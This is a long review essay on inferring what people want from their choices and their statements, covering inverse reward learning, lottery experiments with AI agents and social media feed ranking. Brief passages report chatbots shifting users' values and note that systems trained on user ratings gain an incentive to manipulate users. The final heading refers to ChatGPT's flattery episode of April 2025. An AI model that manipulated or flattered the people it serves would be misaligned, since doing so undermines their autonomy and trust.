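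Beck's rebuttal of Thoma seems right, but an assistant's designers would be no better off even if Thoma were entirely right. The theory they dispute is about how economists use the word "preference" when they model choices. Both travellers take the fast road 88% of the time, so an economist forecasting traffic need not care which of them is driving. But as Beck notes, even a committed believer in the theory can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary sense. Like the waiter, an assistant that chooses roads or books meetings needs to know what a person prefers in that ordinary sense.

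Forecasts can also fail when an observer has seen only some of a person's choices. In another of Thoma's examples, which Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An observer who saw her only on ordinary days could explain every choice by assuming she always prefers coffee, and would then order her the wrong drink before an important meeting.

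### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Most designers rule out the perverse traveller. If the machine assumes that β is positive, two fast trips again make it 98% sure. Few people would object to that assumption about the traveller, but it did not come from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include a judgement about what counts as acting sensibly. They liken their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

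The assumption also has to be fairly accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares standard models of how wants lead to choices. The model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no error. If the traveller takes the scenic road once in ten trips, that model implies that she likes both roads equally. The exponential rule tolerates many kinds of error. For instance, if her true β is 2 and the machine assumes 1, it will infer that her likes and dislikes are twice as strong as they are, but it will still rank the roads correctly.

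That tolerance does not extend to every small error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given size. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. The exponential rule shows one way this could happen. With β = 1, a traveller who takes the fast road on 99% of her trips must value it 4.6 units more than the scenic one. If she takes it on 99.99% of trips, the gap is 9.2 units. Suppose she means to take the fast road on 99.99% of trips, but wrong turnings reduce that to 99%. The machine will then put the gap at about half its true size, and may refuse to pay a toll that she would gladly have paid.

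Mistakes about the world cause trouble too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models are not robust if the machine is wrong about what each action leads to. Suppose the machine assumes that the fast road is jammed half the time, and works out that a trip on it is worth 2 units to the traveller on average. She might get 4 units from a clear run and 0 from a jam, or 2 from each, or 0 from a clear run and 4 from a jam, because she likes to sit and listen to the radio. All three average 2, so the machine has no reason to distinguish them. But if jams really occur on one trip in ten, the averages are 3.6, 2 and 0.4, and the road the machine should book depends on a difference it treated as irrelevant.

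The same paper finds a similar weakness when the machine is wrong about how steeply a person discounts later rewards, and it predicts that both results will hold for most models of behaviour. An example from Beshears and colleagues suggests how easily a machine could get discounting wrong. They describe someone who gives half weight to everything that is not immediate, and a machine that assumed steady discounting would have the wrong model of her from the start.

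These results are all mathematical. They prove that large errors are possible, but are weaker evidence of how often a machine would make them with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment gives some idea, because assistants trained with purely reward-based models of the builder did worst there. Even so, those models did not lead anyone to conclude that people wanted the opposite of what they built.

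### Learning which choices are mistakes

If designers do not know how people go wrong, a machine might learn this from data. Armstrong and Mindermann review earlier work that inferred a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works only for biases somebody has thought to include. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, an anonymous conference submission that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, went further and learned the planner itself. The planner has many adjustable parameters and starts close to the exponential rule, then adapts to fit someone who is systematically irrational.

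That method starts with a planner near rationality, far from the reversed pair, and changes it only as far as the data require. The search will therefore stop at a mildly biased person and never reach a perverse one. The method still assumes that people are roughly rational, but it now uses that assumption to choose where the search begins.

The submission also relied on training in which the machine learns the planner from examples. If the person's goal is already known in some tasks, the machine can compare what she did with what would have served the goal, and learn her typical mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues knew the goal when they tested their models of builders, because it was a house in a blueprint. A designer could ask the traveller to reach a town as quickly as possible, count how often she takes the slower road, and treat those trips as lapses. Applying the results to her own trips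 would require assuming that she accepted the goal in the test, and that she lapses just as often when nobody has set her one. If she took the slower road because the test bored her and the view was good, the machine would learn to treat a real preference as a mistake.

In a more recent example, Zhu, Katt and Kaski's assistant models some rejections of large changes as a result of the effort of checking them. That is probably correct in many offices, but a user who rejects large changes because she dislikes having her work rewritten would behave in much the same way.

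### Looking beyond choices

Another reply is to collect better evidence. Rubinstein and Salant recommend this to economists, who often record only what was on offer and what the person took, although they could record much more. In their example, someone receives the files of two candidates in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. He ignores their contents and takes whichever file is on top, but an observer might think he prefers A. Anyone who also recorded the order of the files over many such choices would notice the pattern.

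The order of the files explains his choices better, but it does not show whether those choices are mistakes. Rubinstein and Salant say he simply prefers the top position. Most people would assume that someone choosing between candidates cares who gets the job, and would conclude that he is being careless. They would probably be right, but their assumption does not come from his record of choices.

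Looking inside the person's head raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented it. Brain activity has no such labels, so somebody would have to decide which activity in Alice's brain represents winning, and would probably do so by watching what she does.

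In practice, people would find out what Alice wants by watching her on other occasions, such as a round in which she knows Bob's cards. If she folds a winning hand, she is presumably not playing for the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works, but point out that it relies on many assumptions about how people behave, which we make without noticing.

### Whether asking solves the problem

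In the formal model, asking the traveller which road she likes would not reveal her preference, because her policy covers everything she does, including her answers to questions. A planner that reversed her preferences when she chose a road could also reverse them when she answered, so she would say "the fast one" while preferring the other.

Outside the model, asking her helps because it relies on a different assumption. Inferring what she likes from her trips assumes that she chooses well, while inferring it from her answer assumes that she knows what she likes and says so. Someone who has mixed up two roads can still say truthfully that she likes scenery. If her trips and her answer disagree, at least one of the assumptions has failed, which no number of trips alone could have shown.

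When a driver's choices conflict with what she says she wants, a machine can infer that one of them is misleading, but not which one. Suppose it starts with even odds that she wants speed or scenery. It assumes a 95% chance that she chooses well and, independently, a 90% chance that she describes her wants correctly. She always takes the fast road but says she prefers the scenic one. Either she wants speed and misdescribes her wants, which has a weight of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, or she wants scenery and chooses badly, which has a weight of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The probability that she wants speed is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. If the machine assumed a 99% chance that she describes her wants correctly, the probability would fall to about 16%. Her trips and her answer are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how far the machine was set to trust what people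 say about themselves.

A scheduling assistant could instead ask her which of her own choices she regards as mistakes. If she answered "Ignore anything I accept after ten at night", the assistant would learn something about her planner that it could not learn from her calendar. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such judgements are stable enough to settle the matter. They cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, participants disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

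These findings show that people's accounts of themselves are fallible, not that they are useless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and hope researchers can identify a small set of these to build into machines. But the agreement has limits. They also cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A machine with one group's assumptions could therefore predict everything a person from the other group does and still reach a different conclusion from her neighbours about what she wants.

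## An experiment with lotteries: choosing compared with explaining

Even without being sure what people want, a designer can test whether people's choices or their explanations better predict what they will do next. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with 267 adults in the United States in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices.

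For each person, two agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 were given the same 13 new problems. One agent received the person's first 13 choices, and the other received only the person's written instructions. Everyone had a reason to write carefully, because their bonus came from a single lottery that either agent might have picked. The 267 people exclude six whose instructions were useless (one had written just "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text that an AI might have written.

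| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy problems | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| A description Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is statistically reliable (p < 0.001) but amounts to only 0.4 of a choice in 13. It looks larger when both are compared with the agent that knew nothing, because the instructions added 6 points to that agent's score and the choices added 9. That agent already did well because some of the problems had an obviously better lottery. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk.

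Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to the first 13 choices. The model estimates how much risk a person tolerates and allows for mistakes using the same exponential rule as in the traveller example. It predicted 75% of the new choices, which is not statistically different from the agent's 74%.

### Why the instructions did worse

Claude's descriptions did about as well as the choices they came from, so a written description can contain nearly all the useful information. They were also much longer than people's descriptions, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239. They used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. That seems right, and one reason may be that people don't know which features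 of a lottery swayed them.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They write that the gap between the two agents essentially closes as people's instructions become more similar to Claude's. But similarity accounts for only 1.3% of the variation in the size of the gap, and their regression still predicts a gap of about 8 points for someone whose instructions match Claude's perfectly.

Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. She then has to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Both probabilities are a quarter of what they were, so expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, implies that she should go for the $30 again:

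u(30) > 0.8 × u(45), so 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(45)

Here u is how much a prize is worth to her, and winning nothing is worth 0. In practice, many people switch to the $45. Ellis and Huang checked each person's first 13 choices for up to four reversals of this general kind. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Each reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent with the instructions and a 2.6-point drop for the agent with the choices. Someone who switches would have to explain how she feels about certainty as well as money to instruct an agent properly, and few people would think to do that.

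### Whether people know which works for them

The agent given the choices did better for 46% of people and the agent given the instructions did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. These shares probably exaggerate how much people differ. The agents disagreed on about a quarter of the problems, or roughly three per person. Two equally good agents that disagreed on three problems could never tie, so luck alone would put one ahead. For someone in the 28%, the order might well reverse on another 13 problems.

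Before making the new choices, people also picked which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out better, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Luck in the scores makes the better agent hard to pick, but people's beliefs were also wrong. Those who picked the agent with the instructions expected it to score higher, but on average it scored lower. Those who picked the other agent were right on average that it would score higher, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

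When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results held. However, the descriptions that GPT wrote from people's choices reached only 71%, no better than people's own instructions. GPT reached 74% when it used Claude's descriptions, so its weakness was in writing descriptions. When an agent had both the choices and the instructions and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain this difference. If so, how closely an agent follows a person's instructions depends partly on which company's model she uses, and she is unlikely to know this.

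### What counts as a correct prediction

The experiment scored each agent against the person's later choices, so an agent got credit for correctly predicting a mistake. This matters most for the people with reversals, for whom choices had the largest advantage. If someone saw her two decisions side by side and called the switch a mistake, instructions that left out the switch would describe what she wants more accurately but score lower. The study therefore cannot show that choices are the better guide where people regret what they choose, as they may after an evening of scrolling. Ellis and Huang leave such settings to future research, and suggest that choices and words might differ because of impatience and the wish to look good.

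In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare situations in which they might want an AI to draft something. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it did not affect their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what they said were right 57.7% of the time, and those based on their choices 61.3%. The same limit applies here, because participants chose between imagined situations, so their choices cannot show when people would be glad of the help.

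### Helping people find the words

A system could help people who struggle to write down what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a dialogue to do this. In their main example, a user wants a software agent that picks apples on a small grid to respect its neighbours. She watches a few varied clips and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent behaved respectfully. A language model infers her criteria, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it steals apples. She can then revise her answers. Next, the system has her judge the clip with the least certain prediction. For example, it would choose a clip with a 0.55 probability of being "respectful" over one with 0.95. It then uses the whole conversation to judge new clips.

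*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by the same researchers, compared this dialogue with a version that collected explanations but skipped the reflection. Reflection raised accuracy from 59% to 68% among 21 participants judging respect, and from 53% to 65% among nine participants judging dilemmas for a self-driving car. The 2024 preprint has the same tasks and numbers of participants, so the two papers probably describe the same studies. Only one pair of participants judged respect by the same set of features, which suggests that a group would have to settle many differences before it could share one rule.

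Reflection did not always beat learning from plain judgements. In the car dilemmas, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own verdicts, without explanations, reached 79%. It reached only 59% on respect, where people's criteria varied more. The dialogue needed just four to six examples. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model might do better.

Participants judged the test clips after the dialogue, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people changing their views to fit the description. That could be reflection working as intended, but conversation can also change people's views unintentionally. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that discussing dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, although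 the models had instructions not to promote any value or recommend any action.

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) use a language model to turn a short conversation into numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." The user then accepts or rejects decisions based on those rules. If accuracy falls unusually low, the system can ask her a question and revise the rules. For example, if earlier batches of decisions averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the system's usual setting would trigger a check when accuracy fell below 65%.

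They tested it on kitchen requests with 30 participants. The rules led to the right decision 84% of the time, compared with about 70% for a method that kept the conversation as a transcript and 61% for one that learned from corrections. On less familiar requests, their lead over the transcript method shrank to two points and was no longer statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences. But the researchers kept the preference profile fixed, so the study did not cover people who change their minds.

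The system might handle such people badly. It adopts a revised rule only if the revision does at least as well as the old rule on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check blocked 25 of 33 proposed revisions. The system would have trouble distinguishing that user from one who had really changed her mind, because it would test her new rule against judgments she made under the old one.

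### Inferring first, then letting the person correct it

The lottery results suggest combining the two approaches. The system would infer a preference from a person's choices, state it in words and let the person correct it. People can probably spot a mistake in a description of their preferences more easily than they can write an accurate description themselves. For example, a calendar assistant could tell its user, "You are happy to meet in the evening," and she could answer that she accepts evenings only when nobody offers an afternoon.

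Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, came closest to testing this. They had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films, with 20 choices each. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their tastes, for instance that they liked highly emotional films. One group could keep or delete each inference. Another could change its strength, on a scale from "skip" to "love". The model then looked for the weights, θ, on ten named features that minimised

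misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here θ̄ stands for the weights that the person's corrections imply, and μ sets how heavily those corrections count. The term with λ keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there are few choices to learn from. The baseline was the same model with μ set to zero, so that it ignored the corrections.

| Task and type of correction | Change in accuracy from corrections | Preference for the corrected summary (0 = neither) |
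|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, change strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Corrections helped most after the first few choices, and less as choices accumulated. When people could only keep or delete inferences about films, they clearly preferred the corrected summary, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have approved a flattering or merely plausible description, or the summary may have captured what they would like to watch, which would not show up in a test against their actual choices.

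People readily adopt a machine's description of their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI's version of it. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text. Some of these writers were probably right, given how poorly people described their taste in lotteries, but a person's agreement with a description is weak evidence that it is accurate.

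*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Meta already runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model infers a user's interests from her recent activity, and the app lists some of them in short phrases. She can add or remove interests, and her edits override later inferences until she changes them. By contrast, Hyk and Saisubramanian's system tests a user's correction against her past verdicts.

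Meta's researchers asked 393 users to rate 7,261 of the listed interests, and the users rated about 88.5% of them as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given in 41% of rejections, was that the user had viewed such content without being interested in it. In these cases the record of the user's behaviour was correct but the interest inferred from it was wrong, and users could correct the mistake once they saw it in words.

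Corrections also changed what people saw. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Those who had added interests liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched those interests and 9.90% of the others. But they spent 10% less time on each matching one, which a company that judged its recommendations by viewing time would count as a loss.

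## Social media feeds: what people click and what they say they want

The lottery experiment could not show whether people's choices or their statements are the better guide to what they want when they regret their choices. Social media is the obvious place to look, because its feeds select posts for billions of people by predicting what they will do, and many of those people say they regret the time they spend there.

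### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version released in 2023. When a user opens her "For You" feed, the software collects about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts she follows. A simple model narrows the pool. A neural network then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that she will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

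score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the software also removes posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements.

In August 2026 X published the weights it was then using. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them. The table applies four of them to two posts, using invented probabilities.

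| Reaction | Weight | Probability for a friend's holiday photo | Probability for a political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| **Score** | | **0.127** | **0.182** |

The insult ranks first because she is more likely to reply to it, even though she is four times as likely to like the photo and four times as likely to mark the insult "not interested". If X gave replies a weight below about 3.9, the photo would rank first, even with the same predictions about her. Li and Gao describe predicting reactions as forecasting and setting the weights as a judgement by the platform. X has changed the reply weight before; in 2023 it was 13.5.

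This is learning from behaviour on a very large scale, but it is not inverse reward learning, because the network predicts what the user would do with each post and does not infer what she wants. The score looks like a reward function, but the company chose its weights. The score also does not represent any uncertainty about what she wants, which Russell's second principle requires. The prediction that she will reply may be uncertain, but the formula does not account for the possibility that she replies to posts she would rather not have seen.

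Every real feed uses more than predicted reactions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes a core ranking algorithm, which combines predictions of engagement, from the full algorithm, which also estimates things such as whether a post is clickbait or comes from a fake account. When X published its ranking algorithm, it left out the systems that predict whether a post breaks the platform's rules, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

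### A user with two sides

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens if a platform sincerely wants its users to be happy but judges this by how long they stay. They set aside the motive of a company that sells advertising, which would want people to stay longer whether or not they benefited. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

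In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side gains v on average from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The impulsive side reacts faster. With probability p, a post hooks it and she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They derive

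expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts she wanted, and the second covers the posts she viewed after she wanted to stop. If the expected benefit is negative, her reflective side keeps her off the platform altogether.

In an invented example, v = 1.6, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She wants five posts on average and gains 0.6 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

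| p | Posts viewed per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4/5 | She stops visiting | 0 |

To a platform that measures time on the site, each step down to the fourth row looks like an improvement, but after that she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

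But a longer visit can also mean that she benefits more. If p is 0 and the posts hold her reflective interest for longer, with q = 6/7, she again views seven posts, but her benefit is 4.2 instead of 1. Moreishness can also come with a benefit. Suppose that more moreish posts are also more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.8p. Her benefit then climbs from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, and is back at 3 when p reaches 3/4. A platform that stopped raising p at 1/2 would leave her better off, but session length keeps rising past that point, so the platform can't use it to tell when to stop.

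In their theoretical model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones. Most people would probably agree about the chips, but this is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said no record of behaviour can supply. The model's assumptions are also rather favourable to platforms. The reflective side forecasts each visit correctly on average, so nobody visits expecting to end up worse off. This excludes people who open the app out of habit and regret it every evening.

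### The audit of Twitter's feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about particular tweets to find out whether their feeds differed from what they said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm chose for each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and reported, for each tweet, what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

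People choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Comparing against the chronological feed separates the algorithm's effect from that choice. The table shows what the algorithm added, in standard deviations, which measure how much the tweets in the chronological feed typically varied.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
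|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For the gap of 0.18, the figure is 55%. So the effect on anger is substantial, while the effect on what people wanted is modest and confined to political tweets. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, and the ranked feed made them feel a little happier as well as angrier. The audit therefore shows a conflict between behaviour and stated preferences only on political tweets,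 since Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer.

A later study compared feeds with people's general values instead of their verdicts on individual tweets. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds for the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach their "For You" feed than posts that matched those values. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats this engagement as a sign that they want more.

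### What ranking by stated preference would cost

Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed based on what they said they wanted. They took the twenty or so tweets the person had judged, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

But most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

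Partisans may therefore want a one-sided feed on reflection as well as on impulse, which makes the two-sided model harder to apply. Milli and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with earlier evidence from Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

The researchers found a partial remedy. When they broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed contained far less hostility and did not tilt towards the reader's own side. But the rule that hostile posts should lose ties was a standard the researchers supplied, not one they learned from what participants clicked or said.

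The new feed drew on a very small pool of posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents if a feed could include some. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit compared the feeds at a single moment.

### Whether better signals would be enough

A defender of learning from behaviour can say that X learns from the wrong behaviour, because some actions take more thought than others. Li and Gao class likes and reposts as fast reactions, and replies and quotations as slow ones, because a person has to read a post and write something before she can reply. They compared posts about the 2024 American election that had equal total engagement. Replies made up 33% of the combined replies, reposts and quotations for posts linking to low-credibility sources, and 46% for posts linking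 to high-credibility sources.

They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation and tested a rule that lowers a post's score unless the model predicts enough slow reactions. At one of the stricter settings, low-credibility posts lost about 8% of their share of exposure. Changing the weights helped much less, and 74% of the 2,083 combinations they tried widened the gap in favour of low-credibility posts. But the rule did not push down posts with misleading claims any more than others, and predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true.

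The Stanford study casts doubt on the idea that a reply shows what a user values on reflection. Spending ten minutes on a furious reply is evidence that a user cared about the post, but she may still wish she had never seen it. In the two-sided model, the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a platform could learn more from whether she comes back the next day than from how long she stays. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender built on this idea, though it would still be wrong about people who open the app out of habit.

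### Buttons, sliders and written instructions

Most feeds let users say directly what they want, but the controls differ in how far they determine what the feed shows. Pressing "not interested" on X gives the neural network one more reaction to learn from. If this raises the predicted probability of the same response to the next political insult from 0.004 to 0.01, the insult's score falls from 0.182 to −0.077 and the holiday photo overtakes it. A smaller rise may leave the insult on top. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued that the large weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code was welcome because it lets users improve their feeds with a little effort, but that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

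According to Antipov, X removes posts that contain a user's muted words, or that come from accounts she has muted or blocked, before it ranks anything. These choices are binding input, which means they determine what the system does regardless of what it predicts she wants. She won't see a post with a muted word even if she would be certain to reply to it. But words and accounts are crude categories, and no list of words catches insults without also catching political argument.

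Feedback buttons have often disappointed people. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with volunteers who shared their browser data, and found that even the most effective button prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations.

Researchers have since built controls that let users set the ranking weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 values used in the Stanford study, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A user sets how strongly her feed should promote or suppress each value, and the system ranks posts by combining these weights with the scores. The approach resembles X's own, except that the scores describe what a post expresses instead of predicting what the user will do in response, and the user chooses the weights.

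In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people looked at two orderings of their own feed and tried to pick out the one based on their values. They could do so, though less reliably as they combined more values. Across 228 feeds, the value-based orderings had almost nothing in common with X's. The average rank correlation was 0.06, which means that the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But recognising a feed is a weaker test than liking it, since a person could correctly identify the feed that promotes humility and still find it dull.

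Giving written instructions takes less effort than setting 19 sliders. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews a user about her feed and checks whether she has answered each question fully. It then writes two or three paragraphs on what she wants to see and how the feed should rank it. The model is instructed to use only what she explicitly said, which is sensible because people readily accept a machine's account of their opinions. Meta already offers a simpler written control, an editable list of interests.

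Few people may ever use such tools. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether through surveys or through controls such as a "Do not recommend" button, and that they therefore still rank mainly for engagement. Better controls might not change this much, because most people will probably keep the default weights that the platform chose, as with the default retirement plans in Beshears and colleagues' paper.

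### When the feed changes what people want

A feed can also change the user's preferences, which have stayed fixed in the discussion so far. Suppose that a month of political posts makes her more combative, and her probability of replying to an insult rises from 0.06 to 0.09. The insult's score rises by 5 × 0.03 = 0.15, so she sees more insults. The ranking's earlier selections helped to produce the reaction it now predicts, even though nobody designed it to make her combative.

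Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports the best evidence that this happens. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 and surveyed them before and after. According to Nature Asia, switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one led them to use the platform more, moved them towards conservative policy priorities and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. The reverse switch had little effect on people's views or on whom they followed.

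That asymmetry may explain why earlier work found so little effect. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps. That experiment turned the algorithm off for people who had already been using it. It also measured a different outcome on different platforms, so the two results may be unrelated. Still, the experiment on X is a reason to doubt that the chronological feed is a neutral baseline. Once the algorithm has led someone to follow new accounts, posts from those accounts also appear in their chronological feed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own audit.

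Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from this kind of influence that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system. They draw on decades of research in psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences partly through what they do and the tools they use. They therefore think designers should ask how a system changes what people want over time, and which changes are acceptable. They don't regard all influence as bad. Schools, for example, try to make children care about fairness, and health campaigns try to make smokers want to stop.

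It is difficult to decide which changes to people's preferences are acceptable. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, compared eight formal definitions of what a system should aim for when its actions can alter a person's reward function. Each definition either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious. Kanwal and Tran propose, among other conditions, that people should endorse the changes on reflection. But someone whom a feed has made more partisan may well endorse her new views because she now holds them, though she might have been appalled by them before. It isn't obvious whether her earlier or later judgment should decide.

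### Whether asking is any safer

A feed can change what people say they want. The experiment on X found shifts in the policy priorities that people reported in a survey. If a platform used questionnaires instead of clicks, it would be surveying people who had already spent weeks with its feed, and some of their answers would reflect its influence.

The way a question is asked can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite a well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Answers also depend on whether people are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A platform that writes the questions therefore has some control over the answers.

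Whether a system gains by changing people's answers matters more than whether it learns from their clicks or their stated satisfaction. A feed optimised for satisfaction scores has the same incentive to influence its users as one optimised for clicks, because it can raise its scores by making them easier to satisfy. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings face the same problem. An interview creates no such incentive if it only records what someone wants and the system using it gains nothing from her reply, although its wording may still sway her.

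Another advantage of a standing instruction is that the feed cannot weaken the user's decision by showing her the content she chose to avoid. If she mutes a word in January, the filter will still apply in June, even if her tastes have drifted, until she removes it. But it will also still apply if she has changed her mind for good reasons and forgotten that the filter exists. A platform could remind her of what she wrote in January and ask whether she still agrees. She would answer according to her preferences in June, but the reminder would let her see what had changed.

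## ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal and the flattery of April 2025
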